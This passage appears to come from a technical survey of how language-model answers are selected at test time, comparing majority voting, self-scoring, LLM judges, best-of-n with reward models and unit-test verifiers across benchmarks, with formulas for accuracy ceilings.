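The probability of the answer token is no better for this purpose. Bahuguna looked at samples from Qwen2.5-7B that disagreed with the most common answer to their question. In at least half of them, the model gave the chosen option letter a probability hundreds of millions of times that of the next most likely letter. The reasoning has already settled the answer by the time the model writes the letter, so the probability reflects little doubt.

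Althoubi tried seven confidence-based methods on eight models and five benchmarks, using signals such as log-probability, output length and the number of hedging words. None of the 280 combinations significantly beat the plain vote after correction for multiple tests. The weighted votes gave the same result as the plain vote in 98.5% of cases, and they were right in 56.3% of the rest.

These results are compatible with the small gain Taubenfeld and colleagues found on about 17,000 questions. Althoubi's largest benchmark had 500, too few to detect an improvement of less than a point. Most of Althoubi's signals were also by-products of writing the answer, whereas P(True) comes from asking the model to assess it. Weighting answers by the model's own verdicts probably helps a little, but a developer who can draw more samples may not notice the difference.

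### Asking the model for the most consistent answer

Another hybrid has the model compare the answers itself. In *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation*, Chen, Aksitov and colleagues (2023) put all the sampled responses into one prompt and asked the model to choose the most consistent one. The method needs no parser, so it can handle answers in different formats. They tested it on PaLM 2-L and GPT-3.5 Turbo with eight responses per question.

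| Accuracy | Random draw | Greedy decoding | Majority vote | Model's choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PaLM 2-L, GSM8K | 82.9% | 85.7% | 90.4% | 90.2% |
| PaLM 2-L, MATH | 28.0% | 30.8% | 37.9% | 37.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, GSM8K | 68.5% | 73.4% | 78.5% | 77.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, MATH | 26.3% | 33.2% | 38.0% | 38.1% |

The model's choice beat a random draw by 7 to 12 points but never beat the vote by more than 0.1 points. This would be expected if the model is mostly finding the most common answer by reading. It is instructed to judge agreement, which it can do without identifying the correct answer. Chen and colleagues concluded that consistency is easier to assess than correctness, because the model's choices matched the vote more often than they were correct.

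The method is an imperfect way to count answers. PaLM 2-L's accuracy on GSM8K fell when the prompt contained 16 responses. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model had trouble with the longer prompt and with counting. Shuffling the responses made little difference, so their order was probably not the main problem.

### Twelve candidates, seven benchmarks

*LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) compares voting and self-scoring on the same pools of candidate answers. Qwen3-235B wrote 12 candidates per question at a temperature of 0.8. It then scored each one separately on a scale of 0 to 10, and self-scoring returned the candidate with the highest score.

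Liu also used a panel of DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5. Each model answered the question once without seeing the candidates, and the software returned the candidate whose answer matched the most panel answers. The last column gives coverage, which Liu calls the oracle.

| Benchmark | Questions | Majority vote | Self-scoring | Panel | Coverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
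| AIME 2024 | 30 | 36.7% | 30.0% | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 40.0% | 43.3% |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 95.2% | 93.2% | 96.6% | 98.6% |
| OlympiadBench | 674 | 65.4% | 62.2% | 72.6% | 79.1% |
| GPQA | 198 | 33.3% | 26.3% | 35.9% | 53.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | 1,000 | 43.8% | 43.9% | 46.2% | 48.9% |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 96.7% | 95.9% | 97.2% | 97.9% |

Self-scoring beat the vote on one benchmark by 0.1 point. When DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote and scored the candidates instead, self-scoring tied with the vote on the two AIME sets and lost on the other five benchmarks. Liu concludes that "a model cannot adjudicate its own candidates".

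That conclusion is too strong, because a judge whose scores carried no information would only match a random draw, which can be much less accurate than the vote. Liu does not report single-sample accuracy for these pools, but the appendix gives a close substitute, the accuracy of a vote among about two samples. Two samples either agree or tie, so this vote is no better than a single draw. Its accuracy is about 91.8% on MATH-500 and 96.1% on GSM8K, compared with 93.2% and 95.9% for self-scoring.

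Self-scoring therefore got about seven more questions right on MATH-500 and three fewer on GSM8K. Neither difference is large enough to show whether the scores were informative. On the harder benchmarks, the comparison vote used at least three samples, so it can't be treated as a random draw. The experiment does show that scoring each candidate once was a poor substitute for counting answers.

The AIME results add little evidence because each set has only 30 questions. On AIME 2024, the vote gave 11 right answers and self-scoring gave 9, with 95% confidence intervals for accuracy of 20–53% and 13–47%.

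The accuracies are also surprisingly low. Liu does not say whether Qwen3's reasoning mode was on or how many tokens it could write, and either setting could have lowered the AIME scores. On GPQA, the 235-billion-parameter model's vote reached 33.3%, below the 36.9% Bahuguna measured for a 7-billion-parameter model.

Grading may explain part of the GPQA result. Liu describes the grading as a match between option letters, but the examples of errors compare written answers. Liu inspected six GPQA questions that the grader had marked as unanimous errors by the panel and Qwen3. On two of them, the answer was right but worded differently.

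The panel did better than self-scoring on every benchmark, so many pools contained right answers that self-scoring failed to pick out. But the panel had other models solve each question again. Liu attributes its advantage to less overlap in errors. The average correlation between errors was 0.68 for repeated samples from one model and 0.47 for models from different families. A model judging its own answers may repeat the mistakes it made in writing them for the same reason. Liu acknowledges that pairwise comparison could narrow the gap. Singh and colleagues' results on programming make that plausible, since scoring answers in pairs worked better there than scoring them separately.

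### When right answers are outvoted

If more than half of the answers in a pool are right, voting picks the right answer, and a judge can at best match it. A judge can improve on voting only when the pool contains a right answer but a wrong one is more common.

In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026), three models each answered the same 150 questions 16 times. The majority vote was right 78.4% of the time, and coverage, the share of cases where at least one of the 16 answers was right, was 87.7%. When the vote was wrong, the right answer was among the 16 in 43% of cases, so a perfect judge could have raised accuracy by about 9 points.

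Korman (2026), in *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data*, reports separate results for questions on which right answers were in the minority. The answers came from Qwen3-0.6B, trained further on GSM8K and on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. The model wrote 32 answers per question, and Korman kept only the questions with both right and wrong answers, so a perfect selector would score 100%.

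Korman measures self-confidence by the log-probability the model gave its own solution, so the model doesn't have to judge whether the solution is correct. On Countdown, the solution with the highest confidence was correct 75.7% of the time, compared with 75.3% for the vote and 56.1% for a random draw. On GSM8K, it was correct only 63.1% of the time, compared with 75.4% for the vote and 63.8% for a random draw.

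Korman also trained a copy of the model that wrote the answers as an "inverse model", using answers labelled right or wrong. Given a question and an answer, the inverse model computes the probability of the written reasoning. Because it was trained on correctness labels, it is not a self-judge, but it shows what could be gained from a better judge.

| Accuracy | Questions | Random draw | Majority vote | Inverse model |
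| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Countdown, right answers in minority | 1,387 | 19.6% | 38.8% | 92.9% |
| Countdown, right answers in majority | 2,096 | 81.6% | 99.1% | 99.5% |
| GSM8K, right answers in minority | 141 | 21.7% | 19.3% | 38.3% |
| GSM8K, right answers in majority | 331 | 84.8% | 99.7% | 92.7% |

On Countdown, the vote still chose a correct answer in 39% of the cases where correct answers were in the minority, presumably because the wrong expressions differed from one another. On GSM8K, it did slightly worse in such cases than picking an answer at random. The inverse model was twice as accurate as the vote in those GSM8K cases and got about 27 more questions right, but it got about 23 fewer right where most answers were correct. Over all 472 questions, the two methods were nearly equal, with 76.5% for the inverse model and 75.4% for the vote.

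A judge that overrides the vote must therefore be right often enough on easier questions to avoid losing what it gains on harder ones. The system can't use the judge only where the right answer was outvoted, because identifying those cases requires knowing the right answer. Strong agreement doesn't reliably show that the vote is right, either. In Bahuguna's highest-agreement group, the most common answer was right 52.5% of the time for Qwen2.5-7B and 28.6% for Llama-3-8B.

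Judging can still beat voting overall. In *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging* (2026), a language-model judge ranked the candidates in pools of eight. Its top choice was right 69.0% of the time, 5.2 percentage points more than the vote, although the vote did better when most of the answers were right. The study concerns multi-agent systems, so it is only indirect evidence about a model judging its own outputs. *The Majority is not always right* (2025) instead uses reinforcement learning to train a model to combine solutions, including ones a vote would discard.

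### Outputs that cannot be counted

A vote requires software to recognise when two outputs give the same answer. For programs whose text differs, it can do this by running them and comparing their results. On BIRD-SQL, a set of database queries, Chen and colleagues got 45.6% accuracy with this kind of vote and 45.5% by asking GPT-3.5 Turbo to pick the most consistent query. Picking a query at random got 41.9%. The model chose without running the queries, but the software had first removed those with invalid syntax.

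Two good summaries rarely share a sentence, so a method can't simply count matching answers. *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning* (2025) adds trainable tokens to each response and uses the resulting numerical representations to find the responses that agree. Chen and colleagues used their prompt asking the model to choose the most consistent response. Compared with the natural baseline of choosing a response at random, this raised the share of answers rated truthful on open-ended TruthfulQA questions from 62.9% to 67.7% for PaLM 2-L and from 80.6% to 82.5% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. A fine-tuned GPT-3 model rated the answers, and such raters agree with people about 90–95% of the time.

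On government reports, having PaLM 2-L choose the most consistent of the candidate summaries raised ROUGE-1, a measure of the words shared with an expert's summary, from 38.5 to 40.2. Asking it to choose the most detailed summary instead raised the score to 42.4. Choosing by detail requires judging quality, which agreement among the candidates cannot measure. On television transcripts, asking for the most detailed summary rather than the most consistent one raised ROUGE-1 from 31.7 to 33.0 but left BERTScore, which compares meaning more than exact wording, unchanged at 58.3.

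## Choosing among more samples: why accuracy levels off or falls

Drawing more samples raises coverage because each one may be right, but each one also gives the judge another chance to accept a wrong answer. Whether a larger pool improves accuracy depends on how often the judge makes mistakes and how the software uses the judge's verdicts to choose an answer.

### A ceiling set by false acceptances

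Suppose the judge accepts or rejects each of n answers, and the software returns one of the accepted answers at random. Let p be the single-sample accuracy, t the chance that the judge accepts a right answer, and f the false acceptance rate. (Bayes' rule above had β and α for t and f.) A sample is both right and accepted with probability a, and accepted, right or wrong, with probability s:

$$a = tp, \qquad s = a + f(1-p)$$

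If the samples are independent, picking at random among the accepted answers succeeds as often as returning the first one accepted. The chance that the first acceptance comes at sample i and is right equals the chance of i − 1 rejections followed by a right, accepted answer, or (1 − s)^(i−1) a. Adding these chances from the first sample to the nth gives

$$\text{success} = \frac{a}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^n\right)$$

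Iyengar proves a more general version that also covers pools of answers from several models. The factor in brackets is the chance that the judge accepts at least one answer, and a/s is the accuracy of an accepted answer. More samples raise only the bracketed factor, so the chance of success rises toward a/s and levels off, but never falls.

With p = 0.3, t = 0.8 and f = 0.2, a is 0.24, s is 0.38 and the ceiling is 63%. Success is 24% with one sample, about 54% with four and 63% with 16. Coverage with 16 samples is 99.7%, so the pool almost always contains a right answer, but the judge's errors still lead the software to choose a wrong one more than a third of the time.

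The 24% for one sample is below the model's own 30% because a rejected answer counts as a failure. Iyengar found the same effect in real software repairs, with a separate language model as the judge. With one patch per issue, keeping only patches that scored at least 0.5 cut the share of resolved issues from 32.5% to 25.1%.

The ceiling depends on the ratio of t to f. In the example, halving the false acceptance rate to 0.1 would raise the ceiling to 77%, while accepting every correct answer would raise it only to 68%. A proof checker that never accepts a wrong proof has a ceiling of 100%, even if it rejects many correct ones.

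The ceiling also depends on the question. On a question the model gets right 1% of the time, the same judge has a ceiling of 3.9%, even though a pool of 1,000 samples would almost certainly contain a right answer. Small pools already cover the easy questions, so most of the coverage gained from very large pools comes from hard questions like this one. Coverage can therefore keep growing over thousands of samples while accuracy hardly changes.

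An experiment that draws only a few samples per question may not show accuracy leveling off. Iyengar shows that false acceptances lower the success rate by at most the number of samples times the false acceptance rate, compared with a judge that never accepts a wrong answer. At a false acceptance rate of 1%, the loss is at most four percentage points with four samples, but it could be large with a hundred.

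Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, analyse a system that keeps drawing answers until the judge accepts one. On average it needs 1/s draws, or 2.6 in the example. When nothing limits how far selection may shift the distribution of answers, its distance from perfect accuracy is

$$(1-p)\left(1 - \frac{p\,(t-f)}{s}\right)$$

In the example this is 37%, which gives the same ceiling of 63%.

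Once the judge accepts an answer, more samples can't improve it, so a system can stop and use the remaining budget on other questions. Iyengar simulated this on CodeContests, with each problem's public tests as the judge. Stopping at the first accepted answer gave about the same success rate with 5–25% less computation. Using the saved computation on unsolved problems, and choosing the model for each new attempt based on the results so far, raised the success rate by 0.56 percentage points.

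### When the highest score misleads

Best-of-n takes the highest score instead, and under that rule accuracy can fall. Suppose a judge gives 1,000 answers, 300 of them right, the following scores:

| Score | Right answers | Wrong answers | Share right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 15 | 56 | 21% |
| 8 | 225 | 84 | 73% |
| 4 | 60 | 560 | 10% |

If the software accepts every answer that scores 8 or more, the judge is equivalent to the one in the previous example, with t = 0.8 and f = 0.2. But a few wrong answers are convincing enough to score 10, and they outnumber the right answers with that score.

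Let R_b be the share of all answers that score b or less, R_{b−} the share that score less than b, and η_b the share of answers with score b that are right. If the software breaks ties at random, the accuracy of top-score selection is

$$P_n = \sum_b \left(R_b^{\,n} - R_{b-}^{\,n}\right)\eta_b$$

The term in brackets is the chance that b is the highest score in the pool. For the judge in the example, the two rules give very different curves:

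| Samples | Coverage | Random accepted answer | Highest score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 30% | 24% | 30% |
| 4 | 76% | 54% | 50% |
| 16 | 99.7% | 63% | 37% |
| 64 | over 99.9% | 63% | 22% |

Accuracy from selecting the top-scored answer peaks at 51% with five samples. In a small pool, the highest score is usually an 8, which is a good sign that the answer is correct. A pool of 64 almost always contains a 10, and most 10s are wrong. Accuracy falls because a larger pool is more likely to contain the wrong answers that the judge overrates most, even though the judge is no worse at assessing any one answer.

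As n grows, accuracy approaches the share of top-scoring answers that are right, here 21%. Iyengar proves this for any set of discrete scores, and for continuous scores if the share of right answers converges as the score approaches the top of its range. This limit can be above or below the ceiling for a random accepted answer. If nearly all the 10s were right, taking the highest-scoring answer would be better than taking a random accepted one.

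In Iyengar's data, the better way to select an answer depends on the benchmark. On MATH-500, the answer scored highest by Weaver, a system that combines several weak verifiers, was right 86–93% of the time, compared with about 81% for answers selected by language-model judges. On GPQA, Weaver's highest-scored answer was right only about 43% of the time, compared with 46–49% for a single judge call. A developer would need some labelled questions to know which method to use.

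When a self-judge gives many answers a 10, choosing at random among them is the same as accepting only answers that score 10. Accuracy therefore levels off once the pool is large enough to contain such an answer. A finer score can separate the tied answers, but it can also rank a rare, convincing mistake first.

### How selection magnifies a judge's errors

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, give a general bound on what top-score selection can lose. They measure the judge's error as the average squared difference between its score and the true reward, over answers sampled from the model:

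$$\varepsilon^2 = \mathbb{E}\left[(\hat r - r^*)^2\right]$$

A second quantity, C, measures how rare the desired answers are among the model's samples. When answers are simply right or wrong and any right answer will do, C is 1/p. For rewards between 0 and 1 and a large enough pool, the expected shortfall from the target is at most of the order of

$$\frac{C\log(1/\varepsilon)}{n} + \sqrt{n\,\varepsilon^2}$$

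The first term shrinks as the pool grows, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a good answer. The second term grows, because selecting from n samples can make a given answer up to n times as likely as it is in a single draw, and so can multiply the average squared error by up to n.

For example, suppose one sample in 1,000 is a wrong answer that gets a perfect score, and the judge scores everything else almost exactly, with right answers just below perfect. The judge's average squared error is only about 0.001. A pool of ten samples contains such a wrong answer 1% of the time, and a pool of 1,000 contains one 63% of the time. Selecting the top-scoring sample returns a wrong answer whenever the pool contains one of these.

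Huang and colleagues prove that in some cases the loss grows at the rate of the second term. These are worst cases, and accuracy need not fall if the judge's errors are not at the top of its scale. For answers that are either right or wrong, they also prove that a well-chosen pool size comes close to the smallest loss that the judge's error allows. The difficulty is choosing that size, which can vary from prompt to prompt.

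Their alternative gives each answer y a weight that depends on its score:

$$w(y) = \max\left(0,\ \frac{\hat r(y) - \lambda}{\beta}\right)$$

The software sets λ so that the weights average 1 and returns an answer with probability roughly proportional to its weight. The setting β (unrelated to the acceptance rate above) limits how much weight a very high score can give an answer. A larger pool then makes the sampling more accurate without shifting it further toward extreme scores, and the guaranteed accuracy does not fall as the pool grows.

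They tested both rules with reward models, which are trained to score answers, often from human preferences. Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, wrote up to 8,192 answers to each GSM8K question. With the weakest judge, which had 1.4 billion parameters, best-of-n lowered accuracy by 5.6% compared with the model's unselected answers. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, it raised accuracy by 13.1%. The weighted rule, using the best β for each case, raised accuracy by 0.9% and 12.4% respectively. So the weighted rule mainly helped when the judge was weak, and the better judge was still useful with thousands of samples.

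The theory allows the score to come from the model that wrote the answers, but these experiments used separate judges.

### When more verdicts lower the ceiling

Taking the majority of several verdicts can raise the acceptance of wrong answers, as the earlier MATH-500 results showed. This lowers the ceiling on accuracy unless the acceptance of right answers rises enough to compensate.

Let t_k and f_k be the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers when the majority of k calls decides. Iyengar proves that k calls give a lower ceiling than one call exactly when

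$$\frac{f_k}{f_1} > \frac{t_k}{t_1}$$

In one of Iyengar's examples, a single judging call has a 75% chance of accepting each of 60% of the wrong answers and a 5% chance of accepting each of the other 40%. One call therefore accepts 47% of wrong answers on average, while a majority vote over very many calls accepts about 60%, because it accepts nearly every answer that a single call would usually accept. If every call accepts the same 90% of right answers and rejects the other 10%, voting doesn't change the acceptance rate for right answers. For a model with 40% accuracy, voting then lowers the ceiling on accuracy after selection from 56% to 50%.

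But a higher false acceptance rate does not always lower the ceiling. If each call instead has a 60% chance of accepting any given right answer, a majority vote over many calls accepts nearly all right answers, and the ceiling rises from 46% to 53%.

The MATH-500 verdicts meet the condition for harm, because a third of the wrong answers were judged correct by at least six of the eight judges. With nine calls instead of one, the ceiling fell on 61% of the questions. Its average stayed at 72%, and measured accuracy changed by between −0.3 and +0.1 points, so the extra calls did little damage but were mostly wasted computation. On GPQA, where the judges shared fewer mistakes, the extra calls raised the ceiling on 86% of the questions and its average from 57% to 64%.

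If a model always repeats its first verdict on an answer, having it judge the answer again does not change the ceiling on accuracy. In Song and colleagues' test, larger models nearly always repeated their first verdict on most answers.

Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2026) prove a related limit in *Best-of-Evidence*. The upper bound on the average gain from further checks depends on how much new information they give the selector about which answers are right. A verdict that merely repeats an earlier one adds no new information.

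### Measured curves with trained judges and unit tests

In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues trained a 6-billion-parameter verifier, starting from the weights of the model that wrote the solutions, and used it to choose among sampled solutions to GSM8K problems. Accuracy improved up to 400 solutions per problem and then fell. They suggest that larger pools were more likely to contain "adversarial solutions that fool the verifier".

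Taking a vote among several top-ranked solutions gave better results than returning only the first. The best number to include was three to five when there were 100 solutions and about 30 when there were 3,200. This fits their explanation, because a single convincing mistake can be ranked first but is less likely to win a vote.

Brown and colleagues found that accuracy leveled off instead. They sampled answers to 128 MATH problems from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and selected among them using a trained reward model, a majority vote, or a vote weighted by the reward scores. Between 100 and 10,000 samples per problem, coverage (the share of problems with at least one correct sample) rose from 82.9% to 98.44%, but the largest accuracy gain from any of the three selection methods was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

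Brown and colleagues checked whether the rare right answers were hard to select because they were lucky guesses, with no valid reasoning for a judge to recognise. They read 105 of the model's GSM8K solutions that reached the right answer, and more than 90% had valid reasoning. Even on problems that the model solved at most 10% of the time, 11 of 15 solutions were valid, and three of the other four came from a problem whose official answer was wrong. A better judge would therefore have had valid reasoning to recognise, at least on GSM8K's relatively easy problems.

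In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) used unit tests as the judge. These tests run a program on sample inputs and check its outputs. They sampled programs from a model until one passed the original tests from the coding benchmarks HumanEval and MBPP, then used larger hidden test sets to check whether that program was correct. For many weaker models, the programs that passed were correct less often than a single unfiltered program from GPT-4o, so those models could not match GPT-4o's accuracy however many samples they drew.

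Stroebl and colleagues report that weaker models have higher false positive rates, while Iyengar reports that stronger ones do, but they define the rate differently. Stroebl and colleagues measure the share of passing programs that are wrong. Iyengar measures the share of wrong programs that pass, which on HumanEval ranged from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o.

Both can be true because a strong model writes fewer wrong programs. Suppose the tests pass every correct program. If a strong model is right 90% of the time and 30% of its wrong programs pass, about 3% of its passing programs are wrong. If a weak model is right 20% of the time and only 5% of its wrong programs pass, about 17% of its passing programs are wrong.

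Drawing more samples can also do harm before accuracy falls, if a wrong answer is worse than no answer. Stroebl and colleagues assigned a reward of 1 for a correct program, a penalty for a wrong program that passed the tests, and 0 if no program passed. With a penalty of 4, the best number of attempts was at most five for all four models they plotted from the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families, even though the scoring ignored the compute used for sampling. With a high enough penalty, the best number of attempts was zero.

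This limit comes from mixing easy and hard questions. With r = a/s as the accuracy of an accepted answer and c as the penalty, the expected reward on one question is

$$\left(1-(1-s)^n\right)\left(r - c(1-r)\right)$$

The second bracket does not depend on n, so every extra attempt helps if it is positive and hurts if it is negative. Across a benchmark, however, the first few attempts settle most of the easy questions. Later attempts go mainly to hard ones, where a passing program is more likely to be wrong.

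### Self-verification with 200 answers

In *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025) found that accuracy kept improving with more samples when a model judged its own answers. They used Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, to write 200 answers per question and judge each one up to 50 times. The judging prompt told the model to rewrite the answer as a theorem with supporting lemmas and proofs, look for errors, and then decide whether the final answer was correct. An answer's score was the share of verdicts that called it correct.

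When the top three answers disagreed and scored within five percentage points of each other, the model compared them in pairs. It looked for where two solutions diverged and decided which was right at each point. It repeated every comparison 100 times, and the answer that won the most match-ups was the final choice.

| Questions | Single sample | Majority vote of 200 | Self-verification of 200 | Coverage |
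| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2024, second exam (15) | 6.7% | 26.7% | 53.3% | 73.3% |
| MATH (500) | 85.2% | 92.0% | 93.4% | 99.0% |
| LiveBench Math (200) | 52.0% | 59.0% | 67.5% | 82.0% |
| LiveBench Reasoning (140) | 45.0% | 53.6% | 69.3% | 97.9% |

Self-verification beat the vote on all four sets, and its results were slightly above the published scores of o1-preview, OpenAI's early reasoning model. On AIME, self-verification got 8 answers right and the vote got 4, but this comes from a single run and is weak evidence alone. The 22 extra right answers on LiveBench Reasoning are more convincing. The tested model is from 2024, so the results are a poor guide to how much of the headroom current models recover.

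One AIME problem shows how self-verification can find an answer that a vote among solutions would miss. Of the 200 solutions, 124 gave the answer 1, and none of these scored above 0.36. Only one solution gave the right answer, 601, and it scored 0.98. The highest-scoring wrong solution scored 0.76. A majority vote among the verdicts on each solution would have accepted both, but averaging the verdicts preserved the difference between them. A pool of 20 solutions would have missed the right answer about nine times in ten.

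Zhao and colleagues also examined only the questions for which the pool contained a right answer, leaving out those that the vote already got right and those that were almost always answered correctly or almost always incorrectly. With the number of verdicts per answer fixed, accuracy on these questions rose as the pool grew, even though the judge had more wrong answers to reject. They call this "implicit scaling" and suggest that a larger pool is more likely to contain a right answer with clear, complete reasoning, which is easier to verify than one that skips steps.

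This is consistent with Iyengar's result for top-score selection. More samples help if the very highest scores go mostly to right answers, as they would if the right solutions were well written. The experiment doesn't establish that writing quality is the cause, because Zhao and colleagues did not vary it separately from pool size.

Accuracy also depended on how the model judged the answers. Self-verification got 467 MATH questions right, but without the pairwise comparisons it got 457, three fewer than the vote. On LiveBench Math, it got 17 more questions right than the vote, and the comparisons accounted for 10 of them. They helped most when the model had given high scores to several conflicting answers.

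Rewriting the solutions made a smaller difference. In a separate test on MATH problems, the model rejected 14% of right answers and accepted 17% of wrong ones with the full prompt. Without the instruction to rewrite, the rates were 16% and 18%.

Self-verification did not always beat the vote. On LiveBench's Olympiad questions, it scored 22.7% and the vote 25.0%, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to an unusual question format that did not suit their method. The smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash, judging its own answers, only matched the vote on LiveBench Reasoning. The pools also stopped at 200 answers, while accuracy in Cobbe and colleagues' experiment began to fall only after 400, so Zhao and colleagues' results can't rule out a decline with larger pools.

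The judging was expensive. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 200 answers with 50 verdicts each would take about 130 million output tokens per question, or roughly $650 at the time. Discarding weak answers after ten verdicts cut this to about $200. Spending the same money on a larger vote would probably not have closed the gap on AIME, where a vote among 10,000 answers was no more accurate than a vote among 50.

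Zhao and colleagues used leftover cases from these experiments to build a test for other models. Each question in the test has one right and one wrong answer. When judging answers one at a time, GPT-4o rejected only 31% of the wrong ones, and o1-preview rejected 69%. When shown both answers and asked which was right, GPT-4o chose correctly 43% of the time, slightly worse than guessing, and o1-preview chose correctly 84.5% of the time.

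## Whether the judge selects an answer or solves the problem again

A judge that reasons at length may solve the problem itself and accept whichever candidate matches its own answer. Its verdicts would then help about as much as extra samples, even if they were far more accurate than choosing a candidate at random.

Suppose a model is right 40% of the time, and two of its wrong answers to the same question match a quarter of the time. When it acts as a judge, it ignores the candidate's reasoning, solves the problem again, and accepts the candidate only if the two answers match. It then accepts 40% of right answers and 15% of wrong ones (a 60% chance of a wrong answer, times a quarter). By Bayes' rule, 64% of the accepted answers are right. This is a generation-verification gap of 24 points, even though the model never checked the candidate's reasoning.

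If a judge only solves the problem again and gives many verdicts on each candidate, an answer's average score approaches the chance that the model produces that answer. The top-scoring answer is then the model's most common one, which a large majority vote would also return. So this judge can't beat a large majority vote unless the model solves the problem better when judging than when answering.

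Some prompts forbid the judge from solving the problem again. One in *AgentV-RL* (2026) tells the judge to inspect the solution step by step and to derive something itself only when a small local step requires it. Such an instruction is a weak control because the model may not comply.

### Withholding the candidates

*Selecting or Solving?* measures how well the judge does without any candidates. Qwen3.5-27B, an open model that accepts video, answers each multiple-choice question eight times, usually from 64 frames of the video. A judge then views its own sample of frames and picks an answer. In the study's notation, its input includes all eight answer letters with repeats, so it can see which is most common. In a separate run, the same judge answers the question without those letters. The selection increment is the difference:

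$$\text{selection increment} = \text{accuracy with candidates} - \text{accuracy without them}$$

On TempCompass, a set of questions about short videos, the judge Muse Spark 1.1 (a model from Meta) reached 87.2% accuracy when it saw the candidate answers, eight points above the majority vote. It reached 88.3% without them, so the candidates slightly lowered its accuracy, and its gain over the vote came from its own ability to solve the questions. On VRBench, which uses long narrative videos, seeing the candidates raised Muse's accuracy by 3.7 points but left it 3.3 points below the vote. Whether a judge beats the vote therefore doesn't show whether the candidates helped it.

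A judge can also return a letter that none of the eight samples gave. The usual scoring counts this as a correct selection if the letter is right. The study's stricter rule gives credit only when the right answer is in the pool, which lowers Muse's accuracy on TempCompass from 87.2% to 83.3%. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on Video-Holmes, a harder set of 1,837 reasoning questions, the stricter rule cuts the gain over the vote from 3.1 points to 1.8, which is no longer significant after correction for multiple tests. Even under this rule, a judge can get credit for solving the problem again, since a judge that ignores the candidates will often arrive at an answer that is in the pool.

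### A model judging its own video answers

Qwen3.5-27B also judged its own answers on Video-Holmes. A single sample was right 55.6% of the time, the vote 58.9% and the self-judge's pick 59.0%. Coverage, the share of questions with at least one correct sample, was 78.8%. The self-judge got about one more question right than the vote and closed almost none of the 20-point gap between the vote and coverage.

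Yet this judge had the largest selection increment of the six in the table, all of which judged the same pools.

| Judge | Without candidates | With candidates | Selection increment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-27B (self-judge) | 27.7% | 56.4% | +28.7 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 32.5% | 51.8% | +19.3 |
| InternVL3-8B | 39.7% | 57.3% | +17.6 |
| InternVL3-38B | 47.7% | 58.6% | +10.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.1% | 62.0% | +7.9 |
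| Muse Spark 1.1 | 59.4% | 61.9% | +2.5 |

The self-judge's increment is large because it did so badly without candidates. It scored 27.7%, half of what the same model scored as the author. As a judge it saw 48 frames instead of 64, and a limit of 1,024 tokens cut off its responses. The limit hurt much more when the model had to solve the question than when it only had to pick a letter. Raising it to 8,192 tokens improved the score without candidates and reduced the increment, so 28.7 points is an upper bound. (The 59.0% comes from a run with the higher limit, and the 56.4% in the table from the original run.)

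The difference in frames probably mattered less. When Phi-3.5-Vision judged the same pools, going from 48 to 64 frames changed its accuracy by only 0.2 points. However, that test used a different model and covered only the version with candidates.

A rough correction is to use the model's accuracy when it writes the answers itself, 55.6%, as its score without candidates. The increment then falls to 3.4 points, almost exactly the vote's gain over a single sample.

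Even with matched settings, a large increment would not show that the judge has good judgment. A judge that copied the majority answer would score 58.9%, an increment of 31.2 points over the self-judge's 27.7%. Qwen3.5-27B may have done something close to this. On TempCompass it picked the most common candidate on 95.1% of questions, and its 0.9-point gain over majority vote was not significant.

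### The same control in mathematics

*Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?* (Farmanfarmaian, 2026) used more closely matched conditions. Qwen3-4B-Instruct answered competition problems either after reading four sampled solutions or from the problem alone, with the same sampling settings and 16,384-token output limit. The model could write a new answer, so the experiment tests what the candidates contribute rather than selection alone.

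| Right candidates out of four | With candidates | Without candidates | Majority vote |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 15.5% | 27.7% | 0% |
| One | 67.2% | 43.0% | 15.6% |
| Two or more | 88.7% | 59.7% | 96.0% |

The model did worse with the candidates than without them when all four were wrong, and better when at least two were right, so the candidates affected its answers. It also seems to have done less solving of its own. When all the candidates were wrong, it wrote about 1,700 tokens on average after reading them, compared with 8,300 when it worked from the problem alone.

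But the model may have used little more than the candidates' final answers. Farmanfarmaian also tested it with only those answers. When at least two candidates were right, adding their reasoning raised accuracy by 16 points if the grader took the first answer in the model's response, but by less than one point if it took the last. The model often mentioned an intermediate value before its final answer, so the 16-point gain is partly a grading error.

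The case with one right candidate is a better test of judgment, because copying the most common answer rarely works there. The model scored 67.2%, far above the 25% expected from random picking. But this was not significantly better than solving without candidates, and the whole experiment covers only 60 problems.

The loss of accuracy when every candidate is wrong also has more than one possible cause. The judge may copy a plausible wrong answer, but long, unhelpful text may cause much of the loss even when there is no such answer to copy. Replacing the candidates with solutions to unrelated problems lowered accuracy by 16 points compared with a fresh attempt.

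### When a verdict is worth more than another sample

If judging a solution amounts to solving the problem again, a developer could instead use the same computation to sample more solutions and take a vote. Singhi and colleagues compared the two methods. With equal numbers of solutions, a fine-tuned Llama judge that gave 32 verdicts per solution was more accurate than voting, and it could match voting with a quarter as many solutions. But each verdict could be twice as long as a solution, so generating one solution and its verdicts could take as much computation as generating 65 solutions. When they included the computation for verdicts, voting was more accurate at small budgets.

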